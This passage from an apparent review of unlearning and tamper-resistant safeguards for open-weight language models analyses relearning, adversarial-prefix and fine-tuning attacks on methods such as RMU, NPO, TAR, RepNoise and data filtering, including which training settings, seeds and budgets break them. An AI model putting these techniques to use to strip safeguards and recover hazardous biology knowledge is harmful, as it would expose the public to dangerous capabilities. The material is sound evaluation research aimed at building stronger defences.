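Prompts made of ordinary tokens are harder to judge. Łucki and colleagues had found a prefix of about 100 tokens that raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9 to 53.9 per cent. Feng and colleagues estimated how much information this would take. Picking one of four options takes two bits, so they put the requirement for 55 per cent of about 1,300 questions at

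$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold $100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500$ bits, so the prefix might already contain enough information to produce the correct answers.

The requirement is actually much lower, because their estimate charges two bits even for questions that a model would get right by guessing. If the correct letters are random, the least information that raises average accuracy to $p$ is

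$$R(p) = 2 - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2 3 \text{ bits per question},$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This is zero at 25 per cent and about 0.27 at 53.9 per cent, which comes to roughly 350 bits for all 1,273 questions. The prefix therefore has room for the answers four times over, and on capacity alone the case is stronger than Feng and colleagues made it.

But the prefix's capacity only limits how much someone who knew all the answers could have stored in it. Łucki and colleagues fitted their prefix to six questions, whose correct letters amount to 12 bits. Their search also compared the RMU model's activations and wording with the original model's, but only on those prompts. It had no access to the answers to the other 1,267 questions, so it could not have encoded them. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidate prefixes by their scores on the full test would have added at most 10 bits.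 The prefix's capacity therefore doesn't explain how the model gets hundreds of the other questions right.

A short prefix could still convey a general hint. For example, if the longest option were usually correct, a prefix that made the model favour long options would raise its score on every part of the test. Such a hint requires very little information, and a prefix fitted to only six questions could still carry it.

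In a follow-up experiment to support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on that model using seven of the questions. When they put the prefix before the test questions and gave them to the same model without the extra training, its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They interpret this gain as knowledge injected through the prompt.

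This does not settle whether the prefix carries answers, because the search again used only a handful of questions. The untrained model also started well above guessing, so it knew some of the material, and the prefix may have helped it use what it knew. A cleaner experiment would overfit the first model on deliberately wrong answers. If the prefix carries answers, the other model should then choose those wrong answers on questions outside the seven.

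In the follow-up, however, a prefix added 14 points to a model that had never undergone unlearning, so some of the 24 points that Łucki and colleagues recovered from RMU may also come from a general improvement at taking the test. They do not report the control for this, which is the original model's score with an optimised prefix. They also removed one direction per layer from the activations, and this is better evidence that RMU hid the knowledge because it restored the original score without an optimised prompt.

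### Recognising an answer and writing it

The way a researcher reads off the model's answer can change the result as much as the attack does. Besides the usual letter score, Feng and colleagues tried leaving out the list of options and computing how probable the model finds the text of each one. With $q$ for the question and $|a|$ for the number of tokens in option $a$, the model's answer is then

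$$\arg\max_a \frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a \mid q).$$

After relearning, accuracy by letter tended to return to the original level. Accuracy by text recovered less, particularly for models treated with NPO.

The gap was even larger for the prefix attack. The model got 53.9 per cent of the biology questions right in multiple choice but only 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer. These scores have different baselines, since guessing gets about 25 per cent in multiple choice and nothing in free text. The lower score should also be compared with the original model's free-text score, because that model may fail to write some answers that it can pick from a list.

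Feng and colleagues conclude that the attack may overstate the model's knowledge. That conclusion is fair if the concern is that a user could get written instructions. But if a model picks the right multiple-choice answer far more often than chance, on questions not used in the search, it must be using something that separates right answers from wrong ones. Unless that is a test-taking shortcut, the multiple-choice score is evidence against a claim that the knowledge is gone from the weights, even if the model cannot write the answer out.

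Comparisons between methods also depend on the format. Feng and colleagues used the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the number of tokens in an answer by the number in the shortest prompt that produces it. A 10-token answer produced by a 5-token prompt has a ratio of 2. The measure partly addresses the worry that the prompt itself supplies the answer, because a prompt shorter than the answer cannot contain all of it. However, an easily guessed answer can also get a high ratio.

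The test used the first 100 questions from each WMDP subject, with a different limit on prompt length for each format. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on the biology questions compared with the original Zephyr model.

| What counts as success | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The correct letter is more probable than the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| The correct letter is more probable than any other token | Much lower | Much lower |
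| The model writes out the correct answer | Lower | Higher |

NPO thus looks better than the original model in two formats and worse in the third. Its comparison with RMU also depends on the format. Most of the attacks by Łucki and colleagues, who scored answer letters, recovered less knowledge from NPO than from RMU. When the model had to write the answer, RMU resisted better, with a median compression ratio of 1.25, against 1.58 for NPO and 2.50 for the original model. The samples are small, but these results are a good reason not to rank methods by a single format.

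### Controls for new learning

One of the three main ways a relearning test can separate hidden knowledge from new learning is to train on facts that are independent of those in the test, as Deeb and Roger did. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses a small version of this control. After training on two of five forgotten topics, an unlearned model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Most of the knowledge did not return, at least under this attack. Telling whether the 9 correct answers were leftover knowledge or lucky guesses would require a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge.

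Another control is to train the model on data unrelated to the target. If the forgotten answers return, the training data cannot have supplied them. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared relearning on equal amounts of data from the forget set, the retain set and unrelated text. The forget set restored performance fastest, but it would also teach a model that had lost the knowledge. The slower recovery on the other two is therefore better evidence that the knowledge remained.

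A failed attempt to recover knowledge by training on unrelated data proves much less than a successful one. In an example from *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to stop it from producing a planted secret. Fifty steps of training on background text did not recover the secret, whose probability stayed below 0.003 in the edited model and also stayed low in a control model with random weights. But a probe could still read the secret perfectly from the edited model's activations, and a single step of training on the secret itself brought it back.

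The most useful control is a retrained model that goes through the same relearning. Let $A_U(t)$ and $A_R(t)$ be the accuracy of the unlearned and retrained models on held-out forget questions after $t$ steps of identical training. The evidence of leftover knowledge is the difference,

$$\text{excess recovery}(t) = A_U(t) - A_R(t).$$

Anything a model learns from the training data, including the test format, should raise both terms. Damage repair is an exception, because the retrained model has no damage to repair. Researchers can check for it by measuring accuracy on subjects that the unlearning did not target. If that accuracy rises just as much, the recovery is probably general repair.

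In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues applied this control to small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. The forget set in their main experiment was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A model retrained without these pictures still got just under half of them right, because it could recognise some from what it had learned about other aeroplanes. Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy to about the same level, which counts as success by the usual measure.

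The researchers then trained all the models further on the retain set alone. The retrained model's accuracy on the forget set hardly changed, but that of several unlearned models rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 100. The retain set alone could not have taught them the answers, because the retrained model had the same further training and barely improved. Unlearning must therefore have left some information about the forget-set pictures in those models.

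This test needs a carefully chosen forget set. When the set contained typical aeroplanes, the retrained model recognised them almost perfectly before any relearning, so there was little to recover. Recovery was also somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with new images of the same kind. Data the model has already seen seem to be better at reviving what it learned alongside them, so an attacker without the original training data may recover less.

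Unlearned models don't always recover more forgotten knowledge than the retrained reference. *UNO* (2025) reports the same comparison for image generators, with 20 forgotten examples and 50 training steps. After relearning on handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model. On celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one. Each result comes from a single run. The digit result could mean that unlearning made the class harder to learn. That would help against an attacker, but it isn't the same as matching a model that never saw the class.

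### Why harmless text can bring knowledge back

Hu and colleagues, who built a benchmark called BLUR, concluded in 2025 that harmless training data was best at restoring forgotten answers when it covered a related topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues found two problems with that comparison. The related texts formed a larger dataset, so one pass through it gave the model more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak.

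Most of the advantage of related text disappeared when every dataset was given the same number of training steps and judged by its best score along the way. On questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler, restored about as much as a description of Harry Potter. The score measured word overlap with the original model's answers, so part of the gain may have been a return to fluent writing.

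Yoon, Hong and colleagues suspected that similar sentence structure mattered more to relearning than topic. They made a model forget ten TOFU authors, then tested whether further training would let it give their full names again. One training set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. In one comparison, training on other facts about the forgotten authors recovered none of their names in 47 steps, although the questions contained those names. Training on the similar questions about other people recovered up to 80 per cent of the forgotten names.

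A retrained model stayed at zero with both sets. This is strong evidence that the similar questions revived names the unlearned model still had. But the recovery rates move in steps of 10 points, which suggests the test had only about ten questions.

Unlearning seems to have mostly suppressed the standard opening of the answer, such as "The full name of the author is", rather than the name that follows. Yoon, Hong and colleagues checked this by supplying the opening, and the unlearned model completed about 90 per cent of the answers with the right name, without further training. When they applied unlearning to many differently worded versions of the questions, supplying the opening eventually recovered nothing.

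A similar pattern appeared outside TOFU, but the evidence there is more limited. The test used ten questions about Harry Potter. Passages containing the answers to five of them restored little of the knowledge, while question-answer pairs about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes, in the same form as the test questions, restored a great deal. The passages were prose, so the two sets of text differed in general format as well as sentence structure.

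In a test using one biochemistry article from WMDP's forget set, the researchers replaced the key terms with nonsense, so that enzymes became "caravans" and an amino acid became a "glyph". Training on the altered text restored almost all of the original performance on five questions. But the text still named one of the enzymes and described where it is found, so the replacements had not completely removed the topic.

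Feng and colleagues had already seen a related effect on WMDP. They trained models unlearned with RMU and NPO on retain-set data written as either multiple-choice questions or articles, and recovery needed fewer examples when the form matched the data used in unlearning. Together, the two studies suggest that a relearning attack may fail because its sentences have the wrong form. A researcher who tries only one harmless dataset can therefore mistake a poor attack for successful removal of the knowledge.

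### What a recovery test needs for each claim

Relearning is irrelevant to the claim that a model does not answer ordinary questions, since ordinary users do not retrain the model. To test this claim, a researcher needs new questions in several formats, including free text, and the original model's score in each format. Without the original score, a low free-text score after unlearning may only mean that the original model could not write the answers either.

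If the claim covers adversarial prompts, researchers should search for a prompt using one set of questions and test it on another. The prompt should consist of ordinary tokens, because an outside user cannot enter soft tokens. Researchers must also run the same search on the original model and on one that never had the knowledge, to measure how much a prompt improves test-taking in general. Multiple-choice scores can be evidence that a usable attack may exist, but written answers are needed to show that an attacker can get the information.

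To test whether knowledge is absent from the weights, researchers should train the unlearned model on unrelated data and on independent facts, using several sentence structures, including that of the forget set. They should put a retrained model through the same steps for reference, as Siddiqui and colleagues did, and test both models on subjects that unlearning did not target, to detect general repair. For WMDP, the reference could be a model of similar ability whose developers filtered the subject out of its training data. If the unlearned model recovers clearly more than the reference, and general repair cannot explain the difference, the result refutes the claim that the knowledge is absent. Recovering nothing supports the claim only to the extent that the attacks were varied and well tuned, and a probe may still find knowledge that training did not bring back.

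The claim that relearning costs as much as learning from scratch calls for training on the hazardous material itself. New learning is then part of what the test measures. Let $N_U(a)$ and $N_R(a)$ be the number of training steps that the unlearned model and the reference model need to reach accuracy $a$. The claim holds if

$$\frac{N_U(a)}{N_R(a)} \ge 1$$

at every level of accuracy that matters, with the learning rate tuned separately for each model. A single measurement after a fixed number of steps cannot establish this, because one model may start slowly and catch up later.

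## Defences built to survive further training

Some researchers try to make relearning difficult from the start, mostly in open-weight models. They want safeguards to be tamper-resistant, which means able to survive changes to the model's weights or internal activations. Some of their methods protect unlearning and others protect the model's refusals, but the attacks on both are similar, as are the testing mistakes that make a defence look better than it is.

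### How RepNoise and TAR work

Domenic Rosati and others introduced RepNoise (short for representation noising) in 2024. Like RMU, it scrambles activations, but it pushes those for harmful questions and answers towards random noise, and does so in every layer. Later training on harmful answers should then have little to build on. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, give the general form of such a loss as

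$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{h} + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}.$$

The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. $\mathcal{L}_{h}$ is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training increases it. $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises activations that differ from noise when the model processes harmful text, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ weight the last two terms. RepNoise's developers reported that a protected model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that a high learning rate could break the defence.

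TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) rehearses the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with an ordinary unlearning method, which turns the activations on the forget set towards random vectors. They then repeat a loop 750 times. In each round they run simulated attacks on the current model, each consisting of 64 steps of further training, and measure how well the attacked model still withholds the hazardous material. They use the result to adjust the weights from before the attack. The objective is

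$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack and the second term preserves everything else. Working out exactly how a change in the starting weights would alter the outcome of 64 training steps may not be feasible. TAR therefore takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the weights from before the attack.

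The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ matters a good deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tried making the attacker's loss as high as possible, but the loss exploded in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell quickly, so the attacker soon recovered. They chose to maximise entropy instead, so that after the attack the model would spread its probability as evenly as possible over the candidates for the next token of a hazardous text. With that loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed across all 64 steps.

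### TAR's own tests

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using 26 attack configurations for biology and 24 each for chemistry and computer security. The configurations differed in learning rate, optimiser, batch size, training data and the share of the weights that the attack changed. Most ran for 500 steps. On average, the attacks raised the TAR model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 28.1 to 35.2 per cent, and an RMU model's from 31.2 to 64.9. The model without any defence scored 70.5, so the attacks restored 17 per cent of the accuracy that TAR had removed and 86 per cent of what RMU had removed. In chemistry and computer security, the TAR model's accuracy stayed within four percentage points of random guessing.

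TAR lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the target by an average of 10.6 points. In the biology experiment, accuracy fell from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent, whereas RMU lost less than two points. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR held up unevenly against parameter-efficient training, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and against some learning rates unlike those used in its training. They expected later work to fix these weaknesses easily, and showed that they could patch particular ones. They didn't test jailbreaks after unlearning.

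The test was broad by the standards of the field, and the developers added any attack they found that broke an intermediate version. That is good practice, but it means they developed the final version already knowing some of the test attacks. The tested attacks also used a much smaller budget than the threat model allows. The threat model excludes only attackers who would spend a significant part of the cost of training a language model from scratch, and 500 steps of further training costs a tiny fraction of that.

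### The same attacks with different results

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested both methods. They used the developers' released protected models and only attacks within the original threat models. At the time, TAR's paper claimed resistance to 28 attack configurations and up to 5,000 steps. The revised version, which cites the re-evaluation and thanks several of its authors, gives these figures as 26 configurations and hundreds of steps.

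Chance variation between runs was enough to change the outcome of an attack. RepNoise's test code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. They also repeated three attacks from the TAR paper. It had reported two as complete failures and one as a partial success, with a score of about 45 per cent on WMDP biology. Those figures all fell within the range of the new runs, so they had not been misreported. But for each of the three attacks, the most successful of the five runs exceeded 60 per cent, close to the original model's score.

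An average hides this: if an attack reaches 62 per cent in one run out of five and 26 per cent in the other four, the mean is 33.2 per cent, which looks like a solid defence. But an attacker can make several runs and keep the best. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.2$, that is 67 per cent with five runs and 89 per cent with ten. TAR's headline figure was a mean over configurations as well as seeds, and Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 biology configurations were variations of the same kind of training on the same dataset.

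Software mattered as well. The developers of both methods had written their own training programs. When Qi and colleagues ran the attacks with a widely used public library instead, the attacks worked more consistently, and RepNoise gave no more protection than the ordinary model had. (The programs also differed slightly in which tokens counted towards the loss, so this comparison changes more than one thing.)

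TAR's resistance to attack depended on the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate rises and falls during training. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the gradients were very large at the start. Qi and colleagues suspect that the first updates wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. Under a schedule with a gentler start, the loss fell smoothly and the attack recovered most of the accuracy every time. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen the entropy loss because the alternative only disrupted the first steps of an attack, but the finished defence still seems to have relied partly on disrupting those early steps.

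Changing the fine-tuning data gave evidence about whether the models still held the hazardous knowledge. Training the TAR model on only its retain set, which contains no hazardous material, restored most of its accuracy on WMDP biology. That data could hardly have taught the model everything it recovered. Training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions, although the method's developers had described it as removing harmful information.

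Sometimes these defences failed without any further training. The first released TAR model scored about 25 per cent on WMDP biology in the standard format, which is marked by option letter. Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format and had GPT-4o and human readers identify which option each written answer chose. The model then scored more than 45 per cent. A second release no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

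Qi and colleagues examined only two methods, and they credit both as early attempts at a hard problem. The defences have some effect, since some of the original attacks still fail much of the time, but they object that the claims made for them covered far more attackers than the tests did.

### Letting the attacker keep training

More seeds and better software could fix these faults in the existing test. Zloczower and colleagues instead asked what would happen if the attacker kept training. They surveyed 15 defences, 12 of them published since 2025. Twelve of the 15 try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse at the same time, so that the harmful model is useless to the attacker.

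Each defence's training objective represents the attack only in a limited way, as a small change to the weights, a few simulated steps, or a link that the developers trained between harmful answers and general ability. Nothing maintains these conditions after release, and enough further training can move the weights out of the region where the protection applies.

To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained each protected model on three passes through 9,000 harmful questions and answers, with a separate run for each of three learning rates. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each of the 72 runs. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a judge model that rates from 0 to 1 how useful a response is for the harmful request.

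All 72 runs ended with a higher score than the protected model had at release, by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one finished at 0.528. Three passes through the data had therefore removed nearly all of the protection's benefit.

The figure of 72 out of 72 is less damning than it sounds, because it counts any increase, and the smallest was 0.022. One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr, keeping its harmfulness score at or below 0.069 throughout. VAA trains refusals under small changes to the weights and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. But it had already lowered Zephyr's average on four general tests from 66 to 43 per cent before the attack. With VAA on Alibaba's Qwen3, the harmfulness score reached 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 while general ability sank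 from 46 to 26 per cent, which an attacker would probably count as a failure. Each run used a single seed. The six defences did not include RepNoise or TAR, so the experiment complements the one by Qi and colleagues rather than repeating it.

The underlying problem is the order of moves. The developer commits to a defence first, and the attacker picks the budget afterwards. Let $C(B)$ be the set of attacks that a person can afford with budget $B$, which covers steps, data and repeated attempts, and let $a(c)$ be the score that attack $c$ reaches. The attacker can get

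$$A(B) = \max_{c \in C(B)} a(c).$$

A larger budget only adds attacks to $C(B)$, so $A(B)$ cannot fall as $B$ grows. Testers try a few of these attacks, and their best score is a lower limit on $A(B)$ but sets no upper limit for larger budgets. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from older research on adversarial attacks, that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

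Testing with a fixed attack budget can also rank the defences in the wrong order. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, propose BECON, which flattens the harmful loss around the released weights so that an attacker's first training steps achieve little. They tested attacks of different lengths, and the table gives the percentage of responses that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

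| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

Testing for only 10 passes would have made BECON look nearly unbreakable, and testing for 20 would have favoured RepNoise. After 100 passes, the three defences perform about equally. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful training but does not prevent it. Their unlearning experiment is less thorough. When they added BECON to NPO, accuracy on WMDP biology was still 26 per cent after three passes of relearning, against 51 per cent for NPO alone. That is a large difference, but the refusal results show that such differences can shrink with more passes.

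### Searching for the attacker's best settings

Length is only one of the things an attacker can vary. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared test that searches over the others. For each pair of model and attack, a program tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the one that makes the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search can select settings that wreck the model. Under one attack, a Qwen3 model got its highest harmfulness score at settings that cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 per cent, and it's doubtful that such a model could give anyone much practical help.

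Hossain and colleagues applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. Every model's StrongREJECT score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst-case score of a Llama 3 model by 0.12, but before any attack the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended version. Since StrongREJECT also rates how specific and convincing an answer is, some of TAR's apparent resistance may just be a weaker model giving worse answers.

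They also rebuilt seven defences from the published descriptions and applied each to three models. Most made little difference under the full attacks. TAR reduced the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

One obvious objection to this comparison is that the attacks got 40 tries each while the defences ran at their default settings. Hossain and colleagues partly answered it by tuning two defences, Booster and a version of TAR. Both still ended at 0.82 or higher against a full-strength attack, but they had been tuned against a weaker one, so tuning against the full-strength attack might have worked somewhat better. All of these experiments concern refusals. The software can also test unlearned models, but the paper reports no results for them.

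The closest equivalent for unlearning comes from Domenic Rosati, whose team had built RepNoise. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran relearning attacks on ten earlier defences at up to five learning rates, with three seeds each. They counted the steps until accuracy on WMDP biology passed 60 per cent. The table shows four of the defences and the undefended model, all on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

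| Method | Accuracy before the attack | Result at the lowest learning rate | Steps to pass 60% at the four higher rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0 | 30.7% after 510 steps | 66 to 126 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 50.6% after 510 steps | 40 to 66 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 55.8% after 510 steps | 23 to 40 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 46.8% after 510 steps | 30 to 40 |
| No defence | 48.2 | 60.7% after 93 steps | 10 to 30 |

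With TAR, accuracy rose by less than two points in 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, and anyone who tested only that rate might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Accuracy passed 60 per cent within about 130 steps at every other rate. None of the ten defences withstood the whole range of learning rates.

The 60 per cent target is above the undefended model's starting score, so the attack must have taught the models something or given them useful practice. The experiment therefore measures how much training a model needs to reach that target, not how much knowledge survived unlearning. TAR does increase the training needed, by a factor of three to seven at each of the four higher rates, but the total is still little more than a hundred steps.

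### How long the defences last, and when a delay is enough

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers claim with what outsiders find. Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in tests by other researchers, the best defences last only several hundred training steps. A year earlier, Casper's talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (2025) gave an even lower estimate, putting the best available resistance at dozens of examples. The talk also described an experiment in which none of eight defences withstood all 11 attacks.

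The comparison mixes units, which makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. One step usually processes a batch of examples, so at 32 examples per batch, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but call both figures "steps". The mixed units don't explain the whole gap, because TAR's original claim was for 5,000 steps, while Rosati and colleagues needed 66 to 126 steps for most learning rates.

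In principle, a defence could make relearning so slow that the delay amounts to prevention. Rosati and colleagues worked out what that would involve. How fast training can go depends on the curvature of the loss, because where the loss curves sharply, large steps overshoot. For a convex loss whose curvature is at most $L$, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss after

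$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ are the starting weights and $\theta_*$ the best ones. If $L$ grows 10,000-fold, the number of steps in the guarantee grows about 100-fold. Their own defence, SpecDef, stretches some of the weight matrices enormously and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The model answers as before, but ordinary further training breaks down.

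Rosati and colleagues then proved that an informed attacker can get around their defence, along with a broad class of others that work by slowing training. If the defence has raised the largest stretching factor to $M$, an attacker who makes the model $k$ times larger can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$. With $M = 10{,}000$ and $k = 4$, the factor drops to 10. The resources the attacker needs grow only in proportion to the size of the model, so Rosati and colleagues conclude that stopping informed attackers will require methods that do more than slow training. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that, with enough data and training, somebody can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder.

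Making a defence onerous to remove may be good enough in some settings. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impregnable. The rating is useful because a burglar has limited time before a guard or the police turn up. A person with a downloaded model has no such deadline. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open whether the right training data would be hard to get. Attackers can also share the result, so one person's extra afternoon of work may be the only delay that anybody faces. There are already thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained specifically to disable safeguards.

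A modest delay is more useful when nobody is attacking. Ordinary users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it on their own harmless data, and they have no reason to try five seeds or search for a better learning rate. Rosati and colleagues treat preventing these accidents as a separate goal from security, and recommend slowing training to achieve it. Filtering hazardous material out of the original training data also makes relearning harder.

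Companies that let customers train a closed model on the company's own servers are in an even better position, because they can cap the number of steps and screen the data. Hossain and colleagues' weaker attack resembles that situation, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful examples. After tuning, the defence Booster cut the harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Hossain and colleagues searched the attack's settings again after tuning the defence, so the improvement does not just come from fitting the defence to one attack configuration. A test with a fixed training budget is reasonable here if the company enforces the same limit on its customers.

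## Studies that test their own methods harder

Some developers attack their own methods much harder than the field usually does. The largest such test, in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), concerns an alternative to unlearning in which texts about hazardous biology are filtered out of the training data so that the model never learns the material. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, has also documented how much more resistance developers claim than outsiders find.

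### Leaving the material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for technical terms that another model had drawn from WMDP's biology papers. The strong filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, which came to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. The weak filter differed only in the final stage, where a classifier kept flagged documents it judged harmless, reducing the share removed to 5.0 per cent. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training.

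A filtered model is roughly what unlearning research calls a retrained model, so the experiment tests how robust that reference is. The researchers compared it with the unfiltered model after circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. An earlier study had found circuit breaking the most tamper-resistant method available. They also combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them. They left out TAR because it was too expensive and delicate.

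The researchers also checked the WMDP biology test for shortcuts. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent, which supports the suspicion that a short prompt can raise scores without conveying any biology. For 405 of the 1,273 questions, three other models all picked the right option without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2 per cent, the strongly filtered model 34.7 and the weakly filtered model 33.9. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the list of options, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. Filtering hardly changed the models' general abilities.

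The main attack trained the models on two passes through WMDP's biology texts, or 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. The researchers ran it four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training a small add-on. The filtered models resisted it better than the models protected by circuit breaking. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. Filtering came second in only one of the tampering tests, which manipulated activations directly and scored the models on multiple-choice questions.

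### How unequal the attack budgets are

O'Brien and colleagues also listed the largest attacks in ten earlier papers that had used further training to recover hazardous biology knowledge from models with at least a billion weights. The table shows seven of them and the new attack. Each figure is the largest from any experiment in its paper, so the figures in a row may come from different runs.

| Work | Role | Unique examples | Batch size | Steps |
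|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (2024) | Attack | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Deeb and Roger | Attack | 628 | 4 | 1,570 |
| Łucki and colleagues | Attack | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | Outside re-evaluation | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | Defence | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Latent adversarial training | Defence | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| TAR | Defence | 54,258 | 128 | 500 |
| Data filtering | Defence | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 |

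Four of the ten earlier papers ran no attack longer than 20 steps. This is not a weakness for Hu and colleagues, because an attack that recovers the answers in eight steps has already succeeded. It is a weakness for papers that propose a defence, because the failure of a 15- or 20-step attack is little evidence that a longer one would also fail.

The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in steps or examples. Data filtering was tested with 20 times as many steps as TAR, but TAR's largest batches were eight times as large. In examples processed (steps times batch size), the totals were 160,000 for filtering and at most 64,000 for TAR, a ratio of only 2.5.

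### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the filtered models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

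Filtering also seems to do little about behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which had 1.7 billion weights and were trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. These models were only slightly more resistant to further training than unfiltered ones, and a prompt containing examples of harmful answers worked on them more often. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply. They also reported a failed attempt to strengthen the filter by training on false biology texts, which often raised the model's scores.

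*Deep Ignorance* gives better evidence that knowledge is absent from the weights than any unlearning paper does, mainly because its models never saw most of the relevant texts. Their multiple-choice scores were still about nine points above guessing, so some related knowledge or test-taking skill remained. Filtering out those texts worked better than circuit breaking against adversarial prompts found by automated search, but worse against prompts with sample questions. The models had no chat training, so nobody could try to persuade them over several turns.

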